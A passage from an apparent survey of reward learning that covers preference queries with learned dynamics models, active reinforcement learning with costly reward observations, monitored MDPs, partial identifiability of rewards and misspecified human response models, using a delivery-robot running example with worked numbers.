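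MoP-RL saves imagined trajectories from every round of planning. Those from early rounds are varied, and those from the last round are close to the robot's current estimate of what the person wants, so the person can quickly correct a mistaken estimate. MoP-RL then asks the person about the pairs of saved trajectories with the highest information gain.

In a simple maze with 60 questions, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 further runs in the environment. PEBBLE succeeded 81% of the time after 100 runs and every time after 200. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 trajectories in the first phase and PEBBLE 150, so to succeed every time, MoP-RL needed 1,030 in total and PEBBLE needed 350.

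The investment makes more sense when many people use the same robot, because the dynamics don't depend on the user. If both systems could reuse their first phase, they would break even at five users. MoP-RL had a clear advantage in an image-only version of the maze. It succeeded 25% of the time after 2,800 trajectories, or 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded even after 8,300. As in the tests of UBP2, a program supplied the answers. It made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close to rank.

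### When the learned dynamics are wrong

A person who watches a simulation judges the simulated outcome, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that its wheels leave no marks on wet grass. The owner watches a simulated delivery that is quick and leaves the lawn clean, and approves. The answer is honest, and the robot may even learn the right penalty for wheel marks, but it will still ruin the lawn because its model predicts no marks. Asking more questions of this kind won't correct the dynamics model.

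Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the agent can't correct such errors by experiment. It has a fixed set of recorded trajectories, such as hospital records, and can only ask questions. For each reward function that fits the answers so far, their method, Sim-OPRL, finds the best policy in the learned dynamics model, with a penalty for relying on poorly known transitions. It then simulates these policies and asks about the two trajectories whose comparison is most uncertain. Sim-OPRL seeks out uncertainty about the reward because answers can reduce it, but avoids uncertainty about the dynamics because the agent can't collect more data. The final policy avoids both kinds of uncertainty, since the agent can't ask any more questions by then.

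The shortfall of that policy is at most the sum of two terms. One, $\varepsilon_T$, comes from errors in the dynamics model and depends on the recorded data. The other comes from errors in the reward and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Reaching a total shortfall of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a number of answers of order

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising $\varepsilon_T$ from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the required number of answers by 4, and raising it to 0.15 multiplies it by 16. Once $\varepsilon_T$ reaches 0.2, no number of answers guarantees the target. This is consistent with Zhan and colleagues' result, because REGIME can keep exploring until its model is good enough before collecting any labels.

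An agent that can still collect data may learn less about the dynamics to learn more about the objective, or the reverse. If the two error terms shrink at the same rate and a label costs eight times as much as a recorded transition, the formula implies that the cheapest plan is to collect four transitions per label.

The table shows how many answers Pace and colleagues needed to reach a policy that scores at least 80, on a scale where the best policy scores 100. The first method asks about the recorded trajectories on which its reward models disagree most. The last method can run trajectories in the real environment, so it also improves its model of the dynamics.

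| Environment | Recorded trajectories | Simulated (Sim-OPRL) | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated cheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated trajectories were better than recorded ones throughout, because they let Sim-OPRL collect answers about policies that might be the best one. Recorded trajectories may all come from poor policies, and learning to rank those is of little use. The gap between the last two columns is widest for the sepsis patients, where access to the real environment reduced the number of answers needed by two thirds. In the small test problem, Sim-OPRL did worse when Pace and colleagues removed the penalty for uncertain transitions, and it needed many more answers when they gave it less recorded data.

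Errors in an agent's dynamics model can also distort what it learns about the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses an agent that can't see the full state and has to infer it with an inexact model. Errors in the model lead to errors in the agent's belief about the state, then in the features it assigns to each trajectory, and finally in the reward it fits to people's answers.

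For example, suppose the robot can't see the marks it leaves and its model predicts half the true number. The owner watches real deliveries and subtracts 1 point for each mark. The robot learns a penalty of 2 points per predicted mark, because that fits the owner's choices perfectly. The two errors cancel while the robot plans with the same model. If an engineer then corrects the dynamics model but not the learned reward, the robot will avoid the lawn twice as strongly as its owner wants. A system that learned both unknowns together may need to relearn its objective when someone improves its model of the world.

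People's answers can sometimes correct the dynamics model too. A planner that searches for high reward tends to find places where errors in its model make the predicted reward too high, a problem called model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences between simulated trajectories to repair the dynamics model. Most pairs of trajectories would cover situations that the model already predicts well, so the method starts its simulations more often from states where the model is uncertain. After each round of answers, it retrains the model and measures the uncertainty again, so that the next questions cover the regions where uncertainty remains high. An observer's answers can thus inform a robot about its wheels as well as its owner's wishes, whereas driving, in the example with $b$ and $g$, could never reveal the target.

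## When the reward is not observed unless the agent asks or pays

A delivery robot can check its model of the dynamics whenever it moves. The model predicts that a turn of the wheels will take the robot half a metre to the left, and the sensors then measure where it is. Ordinary driving produces thousands of such comparisons, whatever the robot is trying to achieve. The robot can also predict that its owner will be pleased with a delivery, but it gets no evidence about that prediction until someone supplies a reward or a judgement.

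This difference in feedback allows the reward-free exploration that Ridel and Cohen studied. The difference is easy to overlook because most reinforcement-learning algorithms receive both a reward and the next state after every action.

### Paying to see a reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action at each step and also decides whether to pay a fixed query cost $c$ to see the reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem in a paper they had first presented at a workshop in 2016. If $i_t$ is 1 when the agent pays and 0 when it does not, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

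$$\sum_t \big(R(s_t,a_t)-c\,i_t\big).$$

A reward counts towards the agent's total whether or not the agent sees it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient. If two treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, another evaluation may not be worth the money.

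Two small environments show when a query is worth its cost. In Late Fork, the agent passes through a series of states with only one action each, then reaches a fork with two. In Early Fork, the fork comes first and there are no choices after it. The agent knows the layout but not the rewards. In Late Fork it should query only at the fork, because it has to take the earlier actions whatever they earn. In Early Fork it should query everywhere, because every reward along a branch affects whether that branch is the better choice.

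Suppose each action always earns 0 or always earns 1, with equal probability, and a Late Fork has one forced action before the fork. Learning the reward of the forced action has no value. Learning the reward of one branch raises the expected reward at the fork from 0.5 to 0.75 in every later episode, because the agent can stay with that branch if it earns 1 and switch if it earns 0. If this query costs 0.5, its expected gain exceeds its cost when more than two episodes remain. In an Early Fork with two actions on each branch, a first query about any of the four actions also adds 0.25 to the expected reward per episode.

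The number of remaining episodes also determines when to ask. Krueger and colleagues show that in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. If a query is not worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile at the next step either, because the agent will know no more and will have less time to use the answer.

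An agent that must pay to observe each reward loses more when telling similar actions apart. Suppose two actions differ by $\Delta$ in average reward, so that telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. If rewards are visible, each trial of the worse action loses only $\Delta$, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. If each observation has a fixed cost, the total is of order $1/\Delta^2$. An agent that never learns which action is better may lose $n\Delta$ over $n$ steps. The worst case is the gap at which the loss from learning this equals the loss from not learning it, which is $n^{-1/2}$ for visible rewards and $n^{-1/3}$ for paid ones. These gaps give the regret rates that Krueger and colleagues report, $n^{1/2}$ and $n^{2/3}$. Over a million steps these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

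Learning the dynamics requires no reward queries, so Krueger and colleagues point out that the agent may do best to learn how the environment works first and then use that knowledge to choose its queries. Zhan and colleagues' REGIME follows the same order.

Krueger and colleagues compared several rules over 4,096 episodes. A rule that estimated the value of information separately for each state or action did better in an environment like Late Fork, where it avoided querying the unavoidable states. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, a rule that queried every action equally often and chose the number of queries by simulation did better. When each query carried a penalty of 10, an agent that never queried also did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic. Krueger and colleagues warn that these tests are not a rigorous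 evaluation.

Planning over beliefs solves the problem in principle. Schulze and Evans treat a hidden reward as an observation that leaves the belief about the reward unchanged, so the usual Bellman equation applies. In practice, a planner can easily undervalue queries. Schulze and Evans first tried BAMCP, a tree search that simulates possible futures. Beyond the part of the tree it has explored, BAMCP picks actions with a simple learner trained only on real experience. A query helps only if the agent later acts on the answer, and this learner did not use answers that arrived during a simulation. BAMCP therefore rarely queried, so the learner had little real experience to learn from.

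BAMCP++ is a version of BAMCP that lets the learner update during each simulation. Both planners were tested on a choice between two actions that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, with a query cost of 0.5. BAMCP scored little better than random choice. With more than 15 trials, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that always picks the better action and is charged for three queries.

On 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ averaged 60.2, while a simpler learner that queried each action on its first few visits averaged 55.7. But in a larger Early Fork problem with 50 episodes, BAMCP++ scored 32.9 and the simpler learner 42.9. BAMCP++ had to search a much larger tree with the same number of simulations, while the simpler learner had more than enough episodes to benefit from its indiscriminate queries.

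### Rewards that are earned but not shown

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always pay to see a reward immediately, but the delivery robot's owner may be out or a sensor may be broken. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while nobody is watching, it receives no penalty signal, even though the spill is just as bad.

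A monitored MDP adds a second process, the monitor, to an ordinary MDP. The monitor has its own state, such as whether the owner is at home, and the agent may be able to change that state. After each step the environment produces a reward $r$, and the agent sees either $r$ or the symbol $\bot$, which means no reward was shown. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of all rewards, shown or not, minus any penalties for monitoring. Active reinforcement learning is the special case where one action always reveals the current reward. In general the agent may have to plan several steps ahead to see a reward, for example by waiting to experiment until it is in a room with sensors.

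A reward can be nonzero even when the agent doesn't see it, so an agent that counts hidden rewards as zero may keep asking to see them when it doesn't need to. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters eight plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and can monitor its rewards, which subtracts 0.2 per step. If it counts hidden rewards as zero, watering a dry plant seems to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. In the experiment, a robot that did this never stopped monitoring. Another robot used the rewards it had seen to learn a model that predicted the hidden ones, and it soon stopped monitoring, though it had to monitor at first to get data for the model.

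### How optimism gets stuck

Many exploration methods rely on optimism, meaning that the agent overestimates the value of whatever it has not tried enough and acts on those estimates. This works if trying an action reveals its reward, because a disappointing result corrects the estimate. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use a corridor to show how optimism can fail when trying an action does not reveal its reward.

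Suppose the corridor has six cells and the agent starts in the second. A coin in the leftmost cell is worth 0.1 and a coin in the rightmost cell is worth 1. Collecting either one ends the episode. The agent initially values both at 1 and discounts by 0.99 per step. If it can see the rewards, it learns quickly:

1. The coins look equally good and the left one is closer, so the agent collects the left one.
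2. It sees a reward of 0.1 and lowers its estimate.
3. The right coin now looks better. The agent collects it, sees a reward of 1, and returns to it in every later episode.

Now suppose the agent sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which costs 0.2:

1. Without the button, the left coin seems to be worth 0.99 and the right one 0.96. Pushing the button subtracts 0.2 from either plan, so the agent goes left without pushing it.
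2. It earns 0.1 but sees nothing, so its estimate for the left coin stays at 1.
3. The next episode starts with the same estimates, so the agent makes the same choice again, and so on forever.

If the agent pushed the button just once before collecting the left coin, it would lower its estimate and go right, earning about 0.86 more in each later episode.

Schulze and Evans explain that optimism fails because an optimistic agent plans as if its optimistic model were true, and an agent that already knew the rewards would have no reason to pay to see them. Posterior sampling fails in the same way, because it acts as if one randomly drawn model were true. Filling the gaps with a learned reward model doesn't help here, since only observed rewards could correct the model. Adding more visible rewards doesn't help either. Parisi and colleagues point out that if every empty cell carried a visible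 penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the agent would still take the small coin to end the penalties sooner.

Their remedy is to stop using reward estimates to guide exploration. At each step $t$, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the combination of state and action that it has visited least often, and counts those visits, $N$. The state includes the monitor's state, so collecting a coin with monitoring on and with monitoring off are separate combinations.
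2. If $\ln t/N$ is above a threshold, it heads for that combination.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The agent learns a separate policy for reaching each combination, using an artificial reward of 1 for getting there. It can always observe whether it has arrived, so it can keep improving these policies even when the real rewards are hidden. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent eventually behaves optimally if it can get from any state to any other, every reward is visible under some condition, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

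They tested the method in eight small environments with six kinds of monitoring, running each combination 100 times. In one kind, the monitor randomly hid nonzero rewards half the time. In another, the agent had to choose the one available expert out of four. Optimism was very efficient when rewards were visible and outcomes were certain, but even random hiding could make it settle on a poor policy. Only the new method usually found the best policy across all kinds of monitoring, although its advantage was not significant in River Swim, where a current pushes the agent back.

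These scores measure how well the learned policy performs without further exploration, so they leave out whatever the agent paid while learning. The exploration threshold was also so low that the agent was still exploring when training ended. The results therefore support using the method for training before deployment, but don't show that it would be good for learning during deployment.

### Rewards that nobody can ever see

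Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, perhaps because a room has no sensors and the owner never goes there. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that can handle this. It estimates the dynamics, the monitoring charges and the environment's rewards separately, and adds to each estimate an optimistic bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The bonus for a reward that can't be observed would never shrink, so the agent would keep returning to look. The algorithm therefore assumes that any reward it has never seen is the lowest possible.

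Suppose an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest, but can never see the result of going left. It chooses the gold bars, even if the treasure is on the left. This policy is minimax-optimal, which here means it is the best policy if every unobservable reward is as bad as possible.

On its own, this pessimism would also keep the agent away from rewards it hasn't seen yet. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes in which the agent ignores the task and earns an artificial reward for seeing something new. After $n$ failed attempts to see a particular reward, it assumes the chance of seeing it next time is at most $1-e^{-\beta/n}$. If $\beta$ is 3, this is 26% after 10 attempts and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up. In practice, the number of these episodes grows only as the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

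Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the minimax-optimal policy for at most about

$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, leaving out logarithms. $S$ and $A$ count the combined states and actions of the environment and the monitor, $H$ is the maximum episode length, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows a reward only one time in 20, the bound is 20 times as large as if it always did. They also show in a simpler setting that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $\rho$.

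One test of the algorithm used a grid called Bottleneck, where a treasure chest gives a reward of 1, gold bars 0.1 and a snake −10. Some other cells also give −10, but the agent never observes this reward. Over 30 runs, the algorithm learned to avoid these cells and reach the chest, even when the monitor showed only 5% of the other rewards while switched on. Giving the algorithm a model of that monitor in advance reduced the training steps by 30%.

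Parisi and colleagues' method kept entering the hidden cells because its initial estimates for them were random and it received no data to correct them. The test favored Kazemipour and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, since the hidden rewards were the worst possible. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older method would eventually avoid such cells if its initial estimates were pessimistic. But their algorithm also did better on 43 of the older method's 48 benchmarks, and about equally well on the other five. Every reward in those benchmarks is visible under some condition, so the advantage there came from more efficient exploration. Kazemipour and colleagues tuned their algorithm's settings by hand for each environment.

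An agent that assumes the worst about everything unseen can leave useful work undone. An owner who wants the plants watered in one room probably wants them watered in the next. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested a robot that saw its rewards only in the left half of a room. Its reward model, a neural network, generalised from the plants on the left, and the robot watered those on the right almost as well. They then added cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different to its sensors.

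A compromise is to be pessimistic only where the evidence is inconclusive. In a further test, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same visible rewards and optimised the robot's policy for the few models in each random sample under which it scored worst. The unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar kinds of plants. The original robot watered one of these kinds about four times per episode on average, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often and still watered the ordinary plants.

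### When the reward is visible but the state is not

The next state can also go unobserved. A doctor, for example, may need an expensive laboratory test to find out what a treatment did. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) reverses the setup of active reinforcement learning, so the agent sees every reward but has to pay to measure the next state. If it doesn't pay, it samples a next state from its learned model of the dynamics and acts on that.

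Their example is a chain of five states in which each action always has the same result in a given state. An agent that moves at random needs 20 steps on average to reach the end. By then it has typically tried both actions in every state, so it could stop measuring after one episode. Standard Q-learning, which has no model of the dynamics, needs several episodes before it begins to learn the value of the starting state, and it pays for a measurement at every step.

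Bellinger and colleagues tested their agent on a chain of 11 states, where each measurement reduced the reward by 0.05, and on three other tasks, where it reduced the reward by 0.01: crossing a frozen lake, driving a taxi, and heating or cooling a container of water to reach a given mix of ice, liquid and gas. The agent learned about as fast as two standard algorithms and earned more reward after these deductions, but the comparison is weak because the standard algorithms had to measure at every step.

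The objective can be fully visible, as when a program that plays a video game sees its score at every step. The reward from the last step can be treated as one more state variable. A hidden reward is then a variable that no sensor measures, and the unknown reward function is part of the unknown dynamics. Liu's example, in which regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, has this form, and an extra sensor would solve that problem. For the delivery robot, the missing variable is how its owner judges the delivery, and usually only the owner can supply it.

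## Why a person's answer is not a measurement like any other

The owner's answer is only indirect evidence of what the owner wants, because the robot has to interpret it with a response model. The robot sees only the combined effect of the objective and the way the owner answers, so it can't check either one alone.

Suppose the robot shows the owner simulated deliveries on a screen. As before, each minute subtracts 1 point from the owner's reward. Two explanations fit the owner's answers:

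- The owner loses 2 points for every metre of lawn the robot crosses and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The owner doesn't mind wheel marks at all. But muddy tracks look ugly on the screen, so the owner answers as if each metre subtracted 2 points.

Let option A cross $m$ more metres of lawn than option B and save $t$ minutes. If $w$ is the real penalty per metre and $d$ is the distortion from the screen, then

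$$P(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-(w+d)m)}}.$$

The first explanation has $w=2$ and $d=0$, and the second has $w=0$ and $d=2$. Both predict a 5% chance that the owner picks a route that saves three minutes by crossing three metres of lawn. On a real delivery, that route loses 3 points if the first explanation is true and gains 3 if the second is.

The explanations also predict the same answer to every other question of this kind, because the answers depend only on $w+d$. None of these questions therefore provides any information gain about which explanation is true. With more answers, the robot could estimate $w+d$ more accurately, but it still wouldn't know whether to cross the lawn.

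### Any objective fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. In the paper, a planner $p$ turns a person's reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi=p(R)$, and the planner includes all the person's biases. The robot is given $\pi$ exactly and has to infer $R$.

Their first theorem takes one line to prove. For any $R$ and any $\pi$, there is a planner that turns $R$ into $\pi$, namely the one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. Every pair $(p, R)$ also has a mirror image $(-p, -R)$ that produces the same behaviour, where $-p$ is the planner that does for any reward what $p$ does for its negative. An owner who never drives on the lawn may want to protect it and act sensibly, or may want to ruin it and always do the opposite of what would ruin it.

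Nobody would believe the second story, but preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for $\pi$ needs only a few extra lines to produce any of three absurd pairs: a person who wants nothing and would act this way whatever they wanted, a person who wants exactly each action they take, and a person who hates each action they take and always picks the worst. No program for a pair that produces $\pi$ can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$, so these three are among the simplest explanations. The true pair and its mirror image are also about equally simple.

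The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that gives the true pair a very short name. There is an argument, but no proof, that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones. A description of a realistic planner has to include, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why this influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

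If the robot can't rule out any reward function, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, with two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Flipping a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other rule guarantees less.

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they err. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. A robot needs some too, but the theorem doesn't establish how many, and a few weak ones might be enough.

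### What remains open when the response model is right

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask what a robot would still not know if its response model were exactly right and it had unlimited data.

| Feedback | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
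| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors | Shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | Always the scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

Boltzmann errors become rarer as the reward they lose grows, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. After discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

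A gap of this kind is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. For a robot that only needs the best policy for the environment it learned in, most of these gaps are harmless, but the one left by error-free comparisons is not. In the earlier ramp example, gripping is worth 10, slipping −10 and the path 4. When the chance of grip is 60%, the ramp is worth 2 on average, so the path is better. If slipping were worth −1, the owner would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the ramp would be worth 5.6 and the robot should take it.

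Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones here because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one option is. But this depends on the form of the noise. Suppose the owner always knows which outcome is better but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, however large the difference between the outcomes. The robot asks about each pair of outcomes equally often and fits a Bradley–Terry model. In the best fit, the path is 2.3 points worse than a good ramp delivery, and slipping is 2.3 points worse than the path. The robot concludes that the ramp is about 0.5 points better than the path, when it is actually 2 points worse.

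A gap in what feedback reveals about the reward can be harmless until the dynamics change. Suppose the robot learns by watching the owner steer it when the wheels grip 60% of the time. The owner's choices reveal that taking the ramp is worth 2 on average. That average fits rewards of 10 for gripping and −10 for slipping, but it also fits a reward of 2 for both. With new tyres that grip 90% of the time, the ramp is worth 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the robot no longer knows whether the ramp is better than the path. Skalse and colleagues prove that when feedback leaves this gap and rewards depend on the next state, as they do here, the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the dynamics have changed.

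### Testing a plant model and testing a response model

A misspecified plant model can mislead a robot as well. But an engineer can set aside some runs, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions, which are what the planner uses, with what happened in the held-out runs. Suppose rewards span a range $D$, and the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Its prediction of an action's expected reward is then wrong by at most $\varepsilon D$, and a robot that makes a single decision with the model loses at most $2\varepsilon D$ in expected reward. If $D$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the loss is at most 2 points. This check works only if the test runs cover the situations that the plan will lead to and the reward depends only on things the robot can observe.

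Held-out answers can only test how well a model predicts answers. In the screen example, both explanations predict the held-out answers perfectly, but a robot that relies on the wrong explanation loses 3 points. An engineer who distrusts a thermometer can check it in melting ice, whose temperature is known, but there is no owner whose true wishes are already known and could be used to check the answers.

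Held-out answers do expose some wrong response models. The robot's model of the owner who misclicks predicts a correct choice 91% of the time for two of the pairs and 99% for the third, but the true figure is 95% for all three. To tell 91% from 95% with reasonable confidence, though, the robot would have to ask the same question more than a hundred times, and the owner would remember their earlier answers. Wagenmaker and colleagues could run their simulated plants for 60,000 steps, but in the studies with a real robot described below, the robot asked at most 12 questions each time a person taught it a task.

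### A person who is still learning

The usual response models assume that people already know what they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a person who has to find out by experience. Suppose the owner has just moved in and doesn't yet know which of four places is best for leaving parcels. Each place turns out to be convenient with its own fixed, unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds:

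1. The owner suggests a place.
2. The robot delivers there or somewhere else.
3. The owner sees whether the place was convenient, which is worth 1 if it was and 0 if not. The robot doesn't see this and can learn only from the owner's suggestions.

Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner and trained a neural network to assist each one. They also trained a robot to assist a person who already knows the best place and only makes random mistakes, then paired that robot with the learners. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no help.

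| How the simulated person learns | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the place with the best record, or sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (a form of posterior sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (optimistic, with some randomness) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
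| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring the person's learning was worse than giving no help for four of the five learners. The exception was the upper credible limit rule, which is important because it is the rule researchers have used to model how people behave in such tasks. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse even with the correct robot, because the training was imperfect.

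The harm arises because the pair can settle permanently on the worse option. Suppose there are only two places, and the owner knows one well but stops suggesting the other after a bad first experience there. A robot that always uses the most frequently suggested place will never go back to the other, even if it is better on average. Chan and colleagues prove that this can leave the pair with regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A robot that accounts for the owner's learning sometimes delivers elsewhere so that the owner can learn, and does so less and less often. In a variant where the robot chose between acting and letting the person act, the trained robot first explored on the person's behalf, then watched the person, then used what it had learned. The robot that assumed the person already knew their preferences skipped the exploration.

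People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. Someone who stays with an option after a success and switches after a failure learns poorly alone, but the robot can infer from each suggestion they make whether the last delivery succeeded. With help, this learner's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

A robot that assumes the wrong kind of learning can also do harm. The first learner in the table benefited only from the robot trained for it, and the robot trained for the near-optimal learner made things worse for every learner except the upper credible limit learner.

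Chan and colleagues chose a setting so simple that the person's learning is the only difficulty, and they tested no real people. Their study shows that the learning can matter but gives little guidance on how to model it. Training a network against a known learning rule leaves open which rule a real owner follows. The rule may also change the robot's task over time. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) points out that even a correct initial estimate of a person becomes inaccurate as the person learns.

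### What the question does to the answer

A person's answers can also change when their wishes don't. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which question order changed how people assessed their own values, and the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. An owner may also answer differently when tired. Repeating a question averages out random mistakes, but not an influence that is the same every time.

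Sometimes the question has no answer. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who hold several priorities at once. If the owner wants wear on the lawn spread evenly, the better route today depends on where the robot drives on other days, which a comparison of two routes leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't even reveal that some such priorities exist. In other cases, two strong priorities conflict, and a person forced to choose may choose arbitrarily.

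Unlike a physical system being probed, a person also draws conclusions from a question about what the robot believes. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question may compare a low route that ends with the dishes stacked and a high one that doesn't, and a person who sees that question will think the robot is still confused about stacking.

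Their robot therefore picks the question $Q$ that maximises

$$I(\theta;q\mid Q)+\lambda\,b_H(z),$$

where the first term is information gain about the person's preferences $\theta$ from the answer $q$. The second is the probability that the person, after seeing the question, would assign to what the robot has really learned, $z$. To compute it, the robot needs a model of how people interpret questions as well as how they answer them.

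Ten people taught a real robot arm to stack dishes by answering up to twelve questions, and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. When the questions were chosen only for information gain, participants answered all twelve and never deployed the robot, but with the combined rule they deployed it after about six. Ten other people in an earlier test found the combined rule's questions easier and rated the learned behaviour about the same. The groups were small, but the difference in when people stopped was large.

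The studies also show that a person can be very unlike a sensor. One participant changed their preferences several times while teaching. Others didn't know what to do when one option had the right height but the wrong stacking and the other had the right stacking but the wrong height.

### Repairing the response model

One remedy is to learn the response model together with the objective. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that gives advice and observes whether the person follows it. The assistant maintains a joint belief about the person's reward function and biases, such as a limited understanding of the problem. It plans with a version of the BAMCP tree search that samples a reward function and a set of biases for each simulated future. Advice is especially informative when people with different reward functions or biases would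 react to it differently.

In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, this assistant did better than ones that learned the reward first and then took over, and better than a version that ignored biases. But the designers gave it the list of possible biases in advance, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Such an assumption doesn't have to be precise. If the lawn robot knows that $w+d=2$ and that the screen distorts answers by at most 0.5 points per metre, then $w$ is at least 1.5. That is enough to decide against crossing a metre of lawn to save a minute.

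Another remedy is to combine several kinds of feedback. For example, if the owner pushes a wheelbarrow round the lawn instead of across it, no screen has influenced that choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two sources leave different things undetermined about the objective, combining them leaves less undetermined than either does alone. However, most common sources leave similar things undetermined in a fixed environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments.

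A robot can create that variety itself. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) let a robot choose which doors to unlock in a maze and watch which way its partner goes. The robot estimated the reward much better than one that watched its partner in a fixed environment. Kleine Büning et al. assume that the partner acts optimally or makes Boltzmann errors. Without some such assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can remain no matter how many mazes the robot tries.

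Designers can also reduce the remaining uncertainty by assuming more about how the person responds, but *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off. A stricter response model leaves fewer reward functions that fit the data, which reduces the error the robot can measure, but if the model is also less realistic, it increases an error the robot can't measure.

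Easier questions reduce random mistakes, as in Bıyık and colleagues' experiments. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) identifies which features a person's earlier teaching left unclear, then asks about those. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. None of these methods removes a distortion that affects easy questions too, such as muddy tracks looking ugly on the screen.

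### Choosing questions with the wrong response model

A robot that chooses its own questions uses the response model twice, first to pick a question and then to interpret the answer. With a wrong model, the choice of questions can change the conclusion. Take the owner who misclicks 5% of the time, and suppose the robot asks about only two of the three pairs of outcomes:

| Pairs the robot asks about | Good ramp delivery minus path | Path minus slipping | Decision |
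|---|---|---|---|
| Good ramp delivery against each of the others | 2.9 | 0 | Ramp |
| Slipping against each of the others | 0 | 2.9 | Path |

Each fit perfectly predicts the answers to its own questions, but the two lead to opposite decisions, and the second is right only by luck.

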